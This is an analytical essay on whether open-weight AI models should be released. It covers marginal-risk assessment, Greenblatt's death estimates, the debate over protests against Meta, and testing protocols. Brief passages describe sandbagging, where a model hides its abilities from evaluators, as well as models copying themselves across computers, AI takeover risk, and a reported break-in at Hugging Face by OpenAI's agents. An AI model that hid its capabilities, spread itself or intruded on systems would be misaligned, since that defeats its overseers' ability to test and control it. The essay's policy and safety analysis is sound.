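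1. *Identify the threat.* The assessor specifies the misuse, who would attempt it and with what resources. Here an unskilled fraudster plans the fraud and has a language model write the emails.
2. *Establish the existing risk.* Fraudsters sent such emails before open models existed, so the assessor needs to know how often they succeeded and how much people lost.
3. *Establish the existing defences.* Email services filter out suspicious messages, and operating systems have protections of their own. These work against a malicious email whether a person or a model wrote it.
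4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* The assessor asks whether open models let fraudsters get past those defences or deceive more people than they could with other tools, including closed models whose refusals they can evade.
5. *Consider new defences.* Email companies can improve their filters, perhaps with AI, and may remove some of the added risk.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* One assumption might be that writing emails was what held fraudsters back. If writing them was already cheap, a model that does it changes little.

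The fourth step depends heavily on what the open model is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraudster can write 1,000 emails a week by hand or 10,000 with a model, that filters stop 95 per cent, and that 2 per cent of the recipients of the rest send money. Writing by hand produces one victim a week and using an open model produces ten, so the open model adds nine. If the fraudster could have used a closed service that shut the account after 4,000 emails, there would have been four victims anyway, so the open model adds six. If an equally good open model is already available, a new one adds none.

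Kapoor and colleagues used the steps to assess a 2023 study of spear phishing by Julian Hazell. They found that he had identified the threat clearly and had partly covered the existing risk and possible new defences. He had not analysed how well existing protections work, whether open models could get past them, or what his conclusions assumed. The study therefore didn't establish whether open models increase fraud. Six of the seven studies they assessed were incomplete in some way.

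The method can also count against open models. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models add considerably to the risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent, because people can retrain the models to depict a particular person, and others without expertise can then use the result. Stability AI released the image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with filters that users easily removed. By 2024 such models could run on a phone, and preventing their spread was generally no longer feasible. Supporters of early restriction can fairly cite this case, since the evidence of harm arrived too late to withhold the weights.

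None of the six steps concerns the effect of one release on the next. Kapoor and colleagues advised policymakers to consider further intervention if research showed the added risks to be significant. Under that rule, a government would not restrict a harmless model, whatever precedent its release might set. But they did not offer the steps as a complete way to decide on releases. They noted that the method doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers, and they left AI takeover out of their study. The method therefore defeats the precedent argument only if the harm a release itself adds is the only good reason to stop it.

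Judging each release alone also lets small increases in risk add up, as Bengio and colleagues pointed out. If two developers finish equally dangerous models in the same week, the second to publish can truthfully say that its release adds almost nothing, and the first might have excused itself on the grounds that the second was about to publish. Comparing both models with the tools available a year earlier would reveal the increase, but it would also hold the second developer responsible for harm that was already possible without its model.

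### What the NTIA concluded in July 2024

The US government applied this approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had called for. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which wrote the report, counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, the risk from other technology, and the risk from weights already in circulation.

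The agency considered whether to restrict model weights, monitor them, or accept or promote openness, and it chose monitoring. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions then or to rule them out later. It judged that no model of mid-2024, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they could get from the internet. Restrictions would have slowed research, including safety research, and might have driven talent and investment abroad. Developers in other countries could have kept publishing. A ban would also have deprived the government of evidence about how people use open models.

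The agency wanted officials to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a risk crossed one, restricting access if necessary. It paid particular attention to the "policymaking runway", its term for the time between when a closed model gains an ability and when an open model matches it. Officials could test the best closed models to learn what open ones would soon be able to do. The agency admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

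Its report also contains two points in favor of restriction. The agency warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after developers had released the models concerned, and it said that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to publish an unsafe one. Its recommendation covered the systems then available, and US policy has since changed. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order reviving the pre-release safety review he had abolished 17 months earlier.

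### Should open models stay behind the frontier?

By 2025 some developers had settled on a compromise of releasing the weights of weaker models while keeping their strongest models closed. OpenAI published gpt-oss two days before it released GPT-5, a stronger closed model, and had approved the release of gpt-oss partly because it was behind the frontier. Meta delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep future ones closed. Ben Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center who had led public policy at Stability AI, criticized this compromise in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay for the website AI Frontiers.

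Brooks wants governments to permit powerful open models by default and to restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. He argues that others besides developers can prevent harm. Banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can repair flaws, and suppliers can control the materials for weapons. He also objects to laws that exempt small models but expose the developers of large ones to uncertain liability. A company that publishes its weights can't monitor customers or show that it took care the way a company that keeps them can, so such laws discourage open release just as open models approach the frontier.

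He most fears what he calls "digital feudalism", an economy in which workers, small businesses and public agencies need AI for everything and must rent it from a few companies. He points to how widely open models are already used as a sign of what would be lost. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. He acknowledges that openness may not prevent digital feudalism, because few companies can afford to train frontier models and those that can may stop giving them away.

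Brooks's argument rests on the principle that a restriction needs evidence people can be confident in. He thinks an estimate of risk should include the confidence behind it as well as the probability and size of the harm, and that officials should not restrict a general-purpose technology on speculative projections. This is his sharpest disagreement with the precautionary view. If an official's best estimate is a 1 per cent chance of disaster, and the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 2 per cent, the expected harm is the same as if the official were certain of 1 per cent. Uncertainty is then a reason to delay an irreversible release while more evidence comes in. Brooks can answer that delay also harms people, and that governments which act on guesses will restrict many harmless technologies for each dangerous one.

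His case rested partly on the claim that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim described models as of August 2025 and needs checking again for each new generation. He also accepted more oversight than his title suggests. If necessary, he would have governments require outside evaluation of frontier models before release and require developers to explain in writing why they decided to publish.

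*Some thoughts on open-source AI* says that open models would ideally trail the frontier by a year or two, so that the world has time to evaluate the dangers and prepare for them. Small firms would still get capable models, only later. Brooks objects that they would spend those years depending on the companies that had better ones. The NTIA's plan relied on the delay he opposes, since officials can learn from closed models in time only if open ones take a while to catch up.

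## The case against precedent campaigns from people who fear AI takeover

Ben Brooks and the companies behind the July 2026 letter oppose restrictions largely because they value open weights. Some other opponents think AI may well kill most of humanity. They expect developers to one day train models whose weights nobody should publish, but doubt that campaigning against today's releases would help keep those weights private.

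Ryan Greenblatt's *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) gives the fullest version of this view. Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent. He expects that releasing the models he discusses would kill a great many people, but he still advises those who fear takeover not to campaign against their release. If his reasoning holds for those models, it holds more strongly for harmless ones.

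### The estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

Shortly before Greenblatt wrote, Anthropic released its closed model Claude Opus 4. The company said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it worried mainly about biological ones. Greenblatt thought other companies probably had such models or soon would, and asked what would follow if one of them published the weights. His figures therefore describe a level of ability rather than any particular model that people could download in June 2025.

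Greenblatt estimated that open-weight models at that level would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. This figure is an average over possible outcomes, so a 1 per cent chance of a million deaths counts as 10,000. Most of the total comes from a small chance of a very lethal pandemic. His example was COVID-19, which by his count killed around 30 million people, and he thought the models would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year".

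Multiplying those two figures gives 30,000 deaths, not 100,000, which would take an added chance of about 0.33 per cent a year. Greenblatt may have had worse pandemics in mind. He writes that the harm has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, extreme events account for much of the average, and that one widely reported attack might inspire others, as mass shootings do. If the added chance were 0.15 per cent, the average pandemic would have to kill about 67 million people to give his total. He doesn't show this step, so his estimate is uncertain by at least a factor of three, the gap between 30,000 and 100,000.

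One reader thought 0.1 per cent was too low. Another pointed to a contest in which the security writer Bruce Schneier collected ideas for cheap and very destructive attacks. Terrorists have not carried out attacks of that kind, which suggests that few of them try to kill as many people as possible. Greenblatt agreed that potential bioterrorists are rare, but thought a handful of slightly competent attempts would justify probabilities as low as his.

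Vasco Grilo, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Greenblatt's post, compared the estimate with past deaths from epidemics and pandemics. From 1900 to 2023, these killed an average of 0.0287 per cent of the world's population each year, which would be 2.36 million people at the 2025 population. Another 100,000 deaths would raise that by about 4 per cent, and 30,000 by just over 1 per cent. Grilo had little idea whether 4 per cent was too high or too low. Greenblatt replied that he knew of more formal models based on expert surveys, but thought nobody had published them yet.

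Greenblatt's estimate also depends on comparing the release with a world in which nobody publishes such weights and closed models have good safeguards against helping with bioweapons. That world did not exist in June 2025. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35 per cent chance that OpenAI's closed model o3, which he described as deployed without safeguards, could already give this level of help to someone who knew how to draw it out. If it could, publishing another model's weights added less risk than he estimated.

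Greenblatt then valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, a range that allows for the wider economic damage of a pandemic. At that value, 100,000 deaths a year cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset this, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by about 0.1 to 1 per cent more than selling access to the same model would. He doubted that it could, and cheaper software and more competition would not persuade him to accept such a release.

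### Why he would still accept the release

Greenblatt is persuaded by the effect of open weights on the risk of AI takeover. He thinks they speed up safety research outside the AI companies, because researchers there can retrain the models and look inside them. He also expects open models to make the public more aware of what AI can do, which would help with both the danger of takeover and the danger that a small group uses AI to seize power.

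Greenblatt puts expected deaths from AI takeover and other AI-related causes at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. To offset 100,000 deaths, the research and awareness would have to reduce that total by about one part in 16,000 for each year the model is available. He thinks they probably do, though he says the answer depends on difficult quantitative questions that he doesn't work through.

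A reduction of one part in 16,000 is as hard to measure as the small change in probability that the precedent argument relies on. Greenblatt therefore cannot dismiss that argument just because nobody can measure its benefit. He needs a reason to think that open weights reduce the danger and that a precedent campaign does little or makes things worse.

Open weights help outsiders make AI more capable, which Greenblatt considers probably bad, although they might also cut the profits of the largest AI companies and so slow investment. The benefit of open weights would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Greenblatt also says he probably wouldn't accept the deaths if he expected governments and companies to handle the later risks competently. One reader suggested that he had left out a harm, because COVID seemed to make societies more reactive and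 worse at thinking, and a wave of bioterrorism might likewise damage humanity's judgement at a critical time.

### How much safety research gains from open weights

Another reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models then available, DeepSeek's V3 and R1. They mostly worked with much smaller ones, such as an 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs and Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter QwQ. A developer could therefore publish its small models and withhold its largest while preserving most of the benefit to research. Small models also take longer to reach dangerous levels of ability. Developers can remove biology from small models' training data at little commercial cost, because customers who want the best answers use larger models.

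One critic replied that researchers did use Llama models with 70 billion parameters, would probably move to somewhat larger ones, and could get close to the frontier with models of that size. The critic also expected large open models to become more useful for safety research as the tools for working with them improved.

Rougher evidence comes from the discussion of Sam Marks's *Thoughts on open source AI* (2023). Two people looked at summaries of about 20 papers that cited Llama 2 and judged whether each did more for safety or for AI capabilities. They thought seven did more for safety, five did more for capabilities, and eight favoured neither. The person who reported the count had believed that the boost to research was harmful on balance, and took the result as a small reason to think that Llama 2 had done good. A difference of two papers in an informal sample of 20 could easily be chance,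 and one important paper on either side could outweigh all the others.

This fits the earlier point that researchers need some capable open models but not every new one. That is awkward for Greenblatt, since the largest models are the most likely to help someone make a bioweapon. If a model adds no danger, even a modest benefit to research is a reason to publish it.

### What Greenblatt would campaign for

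Greenblatt thinks releasing the models he describes would probably do more good than harm, but he refuses to advocate for it. He describes release as "a large tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain reduction in a later risk, and he thinks advocates have better things to ask for. He thinks a company would be taking an aggressive step if it published such a model on its own authority, but he would feel differently if an impartial body, such as a well-informed and representative citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

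He also rejects the precedent argument outright. He thinks a campaign to set a precedent means picking big fights over a demand its supporters may not believe in, for a win he considers questionable and not very valuable. Open-weight models are popular with several important groups, so opposing them uses up political support. He guesses that large companies and governments will probably stop publishing weights without any campaign once models can speed up AI research or spread on their own, which would leave little for a precedent to change. He isn't sure, though. A company might underestimate what its model can do, or might give away even a very capable one because free models increase demand for something else it sells. Nvidia has this motive because it sells chips.

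He uses "advocacy" to mean writing op-eds, lobbying, organising employees or running social media campaigns. Merely saying that a release is unacceptably dangerous doesn't count, and he is sympathetic to people who say so. He would not urge a company to adopt a rule against publishing models that help amateurs make bioweapons, or condemn a release for doing more harm than good. But he would criticise a company that broke its own promise to withhold such a model, tested it badly, or weakened its safety policy without giving serious reasons. Campaigns like these could also set a useful precedent. If companies learn that they must keep their safety commitments, those that have promised to withhold dangerous models will find it harder to break that promise, and nobody has to withhold a harmless model in the meantime.

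Greenblatt wants developers to take other precautions whether or not they publish. They could leave virology out of the training data, which he thinks might cut the risk from an open model by half or two thirds. On his estimate of 100,000 deaths, that would save 50,000 to 67,000 lives a year. Companies that make synthetic DNA could check their customers' identities and screen orders for dangerous sequences. He thinks much better screening could remove most of the risk at this level of ability, though not once AI can help with advanced research on bioweapons.

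He thinks releasing weights will probably become harmful once a model can make AI algorithms improve perhaps 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy itself across computers without human help. He is less certain about models that significantly speed up research into new bioweapons, which is the danger most directly relevant to biological tests of the 2026 models. He would also object to a release that revealed important training methods rivals did not know, although AI companies leak so much that this is rarely the deciding factor. If researchers had largely solved the problem of misaligned AI, he might favour publishing even highly capable models.

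### Hidden abilities and early warnings

A threshold works only if tests reveal what a model can do. One reader of Greenblatt's post feared sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. A dangerous model might hide its abilities from its developer, who would then publish the weights. Copies could then spread beyond anyone's control. The reader considered this the main way that publishing models of mid-2025 ability could lead to extinction, and thought such a model could easily go undetected by the tests of the time.

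If the reader is right, Greenblatt might accept a release that he would have opposed had he known what the model could do. Developers would then have reason to stop publishing weights well before their tests show danger. This argument is about direct risk, because it depends on the chance that the present model is already dangerous. It doesn't support withholding a model known to be harmless, though it implies that harmlessness is harder to establish.

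One suggestion in the same discussion is that some people should call such releases a terrible idea in advance, so that they have credibility after something goes wrong. Greenblatt's advice allows this, since he objects to campaigns, not predictions. But people gain credibility from a warning only if the harm they described occurs. Someone who predicts that a model able to help make a pandemic virus will lead to an attack will look wise after that attack. An attack with a far stronger model does much less for the credibility of people who called Llama 2 unsafe, and they look a little worse with each year that Llama 2 does no great harm.

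### The argument over the Meta protest

In September 2023, people sympathetic to the protest at Meta argued over this danger. *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* (Elmore, 2023) called Meta's frontier models "fundamentally unsafe". Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied the next day that the current models were nowhere near as dangerous as the systems most people in his field feared. He expected the Llama releases so far to do more good than harm. He thought it especially important to say that the protest was about Meta's policy for future models, because many people dismiss AI safety on the grounds that current models aren't dangerous.

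Elmore answered that the models were already unsafe because of what people could do with them, and that later models would be more unsafe because of what they could do themselves. Ngo objected to using "unsafe" for both claims. This lets a speaker alarm people with the larger claim and retreat to the smaller one when challenged. Ngo feared that it would make safety advocates look like "miscalibrated alarmists", and that in five or ten years people would distrust proposals to prevent extinction because earlier claims had proved false. Forum readers gave Ngo's first comment a score of 125, compared with 114 for Elmore's announcement.

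The announcement had also accused Meta of wrongly calling Llama open source. Ngo thought this sounded like a complaint that Meta wasn't open enough, the opposite of what the protesters wanted. Steven Byrnes, another participant, added that if a company fixes what protesters complained about and they then say the fix made matters worse, onlookers will wonder what is wrong with the protesters. Elmore removed the accusation because it was too confusing.

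Tyler Johnston, who had worked in animal advocacy, doubted that protests need such precision. He thought most people hear little more than that a company's AI work is bad, and that this is enough to put pressure on the company. The details matter later, in meetings with legislators and executives. In his experience, vague protests had helped win specific policies for animals. He also thought leaving out the dangers of existing models might itself cause a backlash, since some critics already called extinction a distraction from present harms.

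The commenter orthonormal replied that polls showed many voters were open to hearing about extinction directly, and that campaigners who talked about moderate harms instead might win laws that dealt only with those harms. Johnston answered that AI safety groups could ally with copyright holders and others who had different complaints, and together pass a law requiring frontier models to meet a long list of conditions before release.

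Johnston's reply is stronger for campaigns to pressure one company than for campaigns to set a precedent. Vague public anger might persuade Meta to delay a model, but a precedent's value depends on the reasons for it, as with the proposed bans on Chinese models. If Meta had kept Llama private because of copyright complaints, it could have published a dangerous successor once it had settled with the copyright holders. Ngo's wording avoids this problem and the loss of credibility, because campaigners can say openly that Llama is harmless but the policy behind its release is not. But Elmore found this message hard to get across, so campaigners must choose between a simple slogan that overstates the danger and an accurate one that few people understand.

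On the LessWrong copy of Elmore's announcement, a commenter warned that giving models away looks virtuous, so protesting against it makes the developers of more advanced closed models look better by comparison. Elmore replied that the controversy was mostly confined to the technology world, and that the wider public wanted AI slowed and regulated. Two years later, a reader from outside the field was suspicious of Greenblatt's post, finding it convenient that the leading AI companies, and employees with large shareholdings in them, all seemed to agree that open models meant mass death.

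### Whether radicals help moderates

Another reply to Ngo was that a movement can exaggerate somewhat and still succeed. A participant, simeon_c, thought no social movement had ever been well calibrated, and guessed that alarmism had helped the climate movement succeed. He was comfortable with alarmist protesters as long as there was also a moderate faction. Greg Colbourn added that, as far as he knew, climate protesters had not discredited climate scientists.

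Social scientists call the influence of a movement's radicals on its moderates the radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested it in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. In the first, participants read about an animal-rights group whose demands and tactics the researchers varied, then about a moderate group whose description was the same for everyone. When the first group blocked traffic and threw animal blood and entrails over delivery trucks, average support for the moderates was 5.25, compared with 5.01 when the first group protested peacefully. Support for the first group was 2.99 with radical tactics and 3.94 without, so the radicals lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained. In the second experiment, which was about the climate movement and used a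 different scale, support for the moderates was 73.2 when the other group used radical tactics and 69.3 when it was peaceful.

Other studies point in a similar direction, with exceptions. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25 motorway. It found that the blockade helped a more moderate climate group, but also found some signs of polarisation. *The radical flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, found that radicals raised support for moderates in one study but only reduced support for themselves in another. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged disruptive climate activists more immoral than moderate ones and supported them less. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen,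 summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, concluded that radicals can strengthen or weaken moderates, and are more likely to weaken them when they use violence.

This research supports the Meta protesters less than it first appears to. Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics increased support for the moderates, while a radical demand, such as ending all human use of animals, had no clear effect on that support. Elmore planned a peaceful, conversational protest, so only its demand was radical. The experiments also showed participants two clearly separate groups, one right after the other, which the researchers acknowledge may have favoured a positive result. Social Change Lab thought the effect might work best in large movements, where people can tell the factions apart. Few members of the public could have told AI safety groups apart in 2023, and even in 2026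 some supporters of open weights were suspicious of safety advocates in general.

Simpson and colleagues also did not test what happens when a group's factual claims later prove false, which is what Ngo feared most. They varied how extreme the group's demands and tactics were. A moderate may look reasonable beside someone who blocks a road, but still lose credibility if both said that Llama 2 was unsafe and this proved false.

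### Making enemies in the open-source community

Marks was less concerned than Ngo about what the public would later think of safety advocates, and more concerned about programmers. He wrote that opposition to open-source AI was already creating a lot of animosity among very influential people in the technology industry. He guessed that AI safety had struggled to win support at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in particular because open-source ideas are strong there and their supporters "currently hate the AI safety people". He feared a "major battlefront" that would make agreement much harder, and expected it to be worse than the existing division between people worried about extinction and people worried about discrimination by AI.

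Marks blamed some of this hostility on poor reasoning by his own side. He thought many safety advocates imagine an open model capable enough to threaten humanity's existence in today's world, notice that someone will eventually publish such a model, and conclude that open release should be illegal. But the world will have changed by then, and stronger closed models may help detect and stop attacks. He thought Llama 2 probably enabled no significant new harm and that its release had been good for the world, including for alignment research.

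He preferred rules that take effect only when there is evidence of danger. Such rules would restrict releases if safety advocates turn out to be right, and would let developers go on publishing, with little lost, if they are wrong. He thought the evidence would probably arrive in time, because closed models of the same scale would show the danger first. The blogger Scott Alexander has also argued for waiting. Marks's own proposal for testing models before release follows the same principle, but Marks endorsed only about half of what he had written, mainly because he was not confident that evaluators could foresee every harm.

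His account of MIT is a guess based on one university, and he doesn't show that the hostility has caused safety advocates to lose any particular law or policy. But he does identify a problem that careful wording cannot remove. Ngo's version of the protest would still have asked Meta to stop publishing weights, and people who build software on those weights would still have had reason to resent it.

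### Which objections are fatal

In the inequality given earlier, the precedent argument succeeds if Δp × D exceeds B + C. Lost credibility and hostile programmers mainly increase C, the political damage from a campaign, which someone who thinks billions of lives are at stake could reasonably accept. These effects defeat the argument only if they make Δp negative. That could happen if programmers who would have accepted a rule against dangerous models come to oppose it after years of fighting over harmless ones. Ngo and Marks give reasons to fear this, but no evidence that it has happened.

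Greenblatt guesses that developers will stop publishing on their own, which would reduce Δp, but probably not by enough to defeat the argument. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that they continue, a precedent that cut that chance by one-fiftieth would lower the probability of a dangerous release by 0.2 percentage points. This is more than the 0.15 points needed in the earlier example with a million deaths. For this objection to succeed, Greenblatt would have to be nearly certain that developers will stop, or that a precedent would not influence those who don't.

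His point about safety research is a stronger objection. When D is human extinction, the ordinary benefits of a present model are tiny compared with D. But if open models help researchers prevent a takeover, B also includes a lower chance of extinction, so a larger D raises both sides of the inequality. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a campaign cuts the chance of a dangerous release by 0.5 percentage points, and that one such release in ten would lead to takeover. The campaign then lowers the risk of takeover by 0.05 points. If the research it prevents would have lowered that risk by 0.1 points, the campaign makes extinction more likely.

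How often this happens depends on which releases the campaign would block. If researchers rely mainly on smaller models, a campaign against only the largest releases would hardly affect their work. A rule that also blocked the release of Llama 2 would have taken away a model they were using.

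## The case for testing each model instead of setting a precedent

A rule against publishing weights would have stopped Llama 2 along with any dangerous model that came later. Some people would prefer a rule that requires testing what each model can do before its weights are published, and keeps the weights private only if the model is dangerous. Harmless models would still be released after a short delay. On this view, developers need to get into the habit of testing now.

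### Sam Marks's protocol

In *Thoughts on open source AI*, Sam Marks bases one version of this case on a practice from computer security. If someone finds a flaw in widely used software, publishing it at once would let criminals use it, but keeping it secret would leave it unrepaired, and a criminal might find it later. Security researchers therefore usually tell the people affected, give them a fixed time to make repairs, and then publish. When Google broke SHA-1, a method of computing a short fingerprint for a file, it announced the break but left out details that others would need to repeat it quickly, giving users 90 days to stop relying on SHA-1.

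Marks would treat a model's dangerous ability as a flaw in society's defences. A developer that wanted to publish the weights would go through four steps.

1. *Evaluate.* Evaluators look for significant harms that the model would newly make possible. They need every tool a downloader would have, so they fine-tune the model, connect it to other software and let it consult the best closed model. They might ask the closed model for a list of ways to seize power, then train the new model to carry out the steps.
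2. *Disclose.* The developer reports any dangerous abilities to the government, an outside monitor or the people at risk.
3. *Prepare.* The developer works with them until society can withstand everyone having the model. If the model can write expert phishing emails to huge numbers of people, somebody has to provide a free tool that reliably detects them. If it can guide an amateur through making a new pathogen, governments might shut down DNA-synthesis companies that don't screen their orders.
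4. *Release.* Once somebody certifies that society is ready, the developer may publish. A developer that publishes earlier might be liable for the harm.

Marks left blanks for who would evaluate the model and who would certify that society was ready. He thought the preparations were worth making even if the developer never published the weights, because a later AI system could exploit the same weaknesses.

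Marks applied the protocol to two cases. Llama 2 probably made no significant new harm possible, so nobody had to prepare and Meta could publish it. A version of Llama 2 retrained on virology texts had given hackathon participants useful instructions for obtaining the 1918 influenza virus, but Marks did not count this as a new harm because nobody knew how much worse they would have done with only the internet. His second case was a hypothetical model that discovers how to turn rocks and air into a black hole. If no defence is possible, the developer could never publish the model, and Marks hoped that even strong supporters of open source would agree.

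The protocol appeals to people who disagree about how dangerous open models will become. If the models stay harmless for decades, as many supporters of open source expect, the protocol only requires a brief check before each release. Marks guessed that the best models would be able to cause major catastrophes within a few years, and that society would not be able to prepare in time. In that case, he wrote, his protocol would be a ban "with extra steps".

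### Objections to the protocol

Marks mainly doubted whether evaluators could foresee every new harm. A commenter thought they could not, since the possible harms of a model that anyone can retrain and connect to other tools are endless. The commenter added that even closed models would fail by that standard. A government can make the task manageable by listing the harms to test for, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but then nobody has to test for any others.

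The same commenter pointed out that many small teams publish modified versions of Llama, and few could afford a thorough evaluation. Another expected that paperwork and lawyers' fees would keep small teams out. Marks replied that the protocol could cover only models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. The small teams would then avoid the cost, but the evaluators of the original model would have to anticipate what those teams might do with it. That is why Marks wants evaluators to fine-tune the model themselves.

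An exemption for small teams doesn't help a medium-sized company that competes with the largest ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks and other critics see a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the biggest companies from competitors. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, says he thinks many people in the debate are sincere about safety, but that OpenAI and Anthropic are also vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Both criticisms are reasons to keep the leading companies from writing the tests, and they would apply equally to a general rule against open weights.

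Preparation may also never happen. In computer security, the deadline pushes people to make repairs. Marks dropped the deadline because he didn't want a developer to publish a catastrophic model just because others had been slow. Without it, they could delay forever without penalty, and he suggested that the government fine companies that delayed. One commenter feared that a developer would announce a four-year plan for defence against biological weapons, find after four years that the defences weren't in place, and push to publish anyway.

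Later tools could make a published model more dangerous than it was when tested. A model that is harmless when used alongside today's best closed model might be dangerous alongside next year's. One commenter thought better fine-tuning and supporting software might be enough for GPT-4 to make a lot of money from cybercrime. They put the chance of such a sudden jump at perhaps 1 to 5 per cent and suggested accepting the risk, since AI probably posed larger dangers elsewhere. Another commenter replied that researchers had enough experience of such improvements to estimate their size and leave a safety margin. A margin means withholding some models that would have turned out to be harmless. Setting a precedent would also mean withholding harmless models, but the reason for a margin is uncertainty about what the models could do.

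### How far ahead closed models are

Marks's hope depended on closed models staying well ahead of open ones and helping to stop attacks. He imagined the best open-weight model trailing the best closed one by two years. He thought this was about right in 2023, since Llama 2 was slightly worse than GPT-3.5, which had been released 20 months earlier. Estimates of this lag are much shorter in 2026. Scott Alexander puts it at about six months in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, and Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla of just over four months.

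Marks's protocol still works if open models lag only slightly behind closed ones, because a developer must wait until society has prepared, however long that takes. But a short lag makes a longer wait more likely, since defenders have less of an advantage. If open models overtook closed ones, Marks thought his protocol would become a ban on any open model that could cause significant new harms but couldn't also reliably prevent them.

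Defenders must also be able to use the closed models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards on leading closed models blocked the Hugging Face team's requests for help analysing the attack, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own servers. Marks's plan therefore requires closed models to be more capable than open ones and their providers to be able to recognise legitimate defenders.

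### Richard Ngo's fixed delay

Richard Ngo, who had objected to the wording of the Meta protest, adapted Marks's idea in July 2024. He would require a delay in releasing weights only if open models seemed likely to catch up with or overtake closed ones. During the delay, people could use the new model in their defences, perhaps through the developer's service. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in much this way.

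Ngo wanted the delay to have a fixed length because he expected an open-ended process to get stuck in red tape and lobbying. A known date also restores the incentive that Marks removed, since a bank that knows the weights will be public in six months has a reason to repair its systems before then. But in Marks's second case, the developer may publish the model that makes black holes when the period ends, even if no one has found a defence. Ngo also thought that models able to design new weapons of mass destruction called for great care, so he may not have meant the delay to be the only safeguard.

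The American AI Security Act, a bill that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in the US Congress on 10 November 2026, combines a test with a deadline. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to examine a powerful new model, with one possible extension of 30 days. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government failed to finish in time. The deadline would prevent the stalling Ngo feared without automatically allowing the release of a model the agency had found dangerous. But it would also allow the release of a dangerous model if the agency were merely slow, and releasing weights can't be undone.

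### Promises tied to capability thresholds

Developers can commit to testing without waiting for a law. Several have published responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises not to train or deploy a model unless it can argue that doing so is safe. These policies usually rely on capability thresholds, levels of measured ability at which a stated restriction takes effect. According to Marks, a company might argue that the model is too weak to do serious damage, that the safeguards on its service keep the model from attempting harm, or that the model works in an environment so tightly controlled that any attempt would fail.

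A developer that publishes a model's weights can't rely on its own service or a controlled environment for safety, because outsiders will run the model wherever they like. In 2023, the developer could still argue that the model was too weak to be dangerous. As models improve, it will increasingly have to argue that the rest of the world can withstand them, which is what Marks's preparation step is for.

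OpenAI followed such a policy with gpt-oss in 2025. It delayed the release for further safety tests and trained the model to perform malicious tasks, to see how much harm an attacker could do with it. It published the weights after concluding that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this comparison a moving target, because each release raises the baseline for the next. They also object that OpenAI had no outside supervision.

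A company's threshold doesn't bind its competitors either. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it warned of a possible weapons risk and kept the weights private. Özcan and colleagues point out that by July, DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure how much a model helps with making weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but nobody outside the companies could check because the companies had not agreed on a test.

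### Amodei's position and the models that fail

In a statement of 27 July 2026, published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei calls for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Before release, developers would test for cyber and biological risks, and for alignment risks, which come from a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei thinks open weights may well be riskier, but he wants the size of that risk to "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". This approach gives no grounds for withholding a model known to be harmless. He also mentions research, partly by Anthropic, on training methods that might make open models safer, so if a model fails the tests one year, its successor might still be safe to release.

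Alexander complained that the statement was ambiguous. Amodei supported open models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. As far as Alexander could tell, Amodei did not address this beyond "inviting readers to draw the obvious conclusion", which is that open models would start to fail the test and their developers would have to withhold them. Even if every leading open model failed, Amodei could truthfully say he had never called for a ban on open weights as a category.

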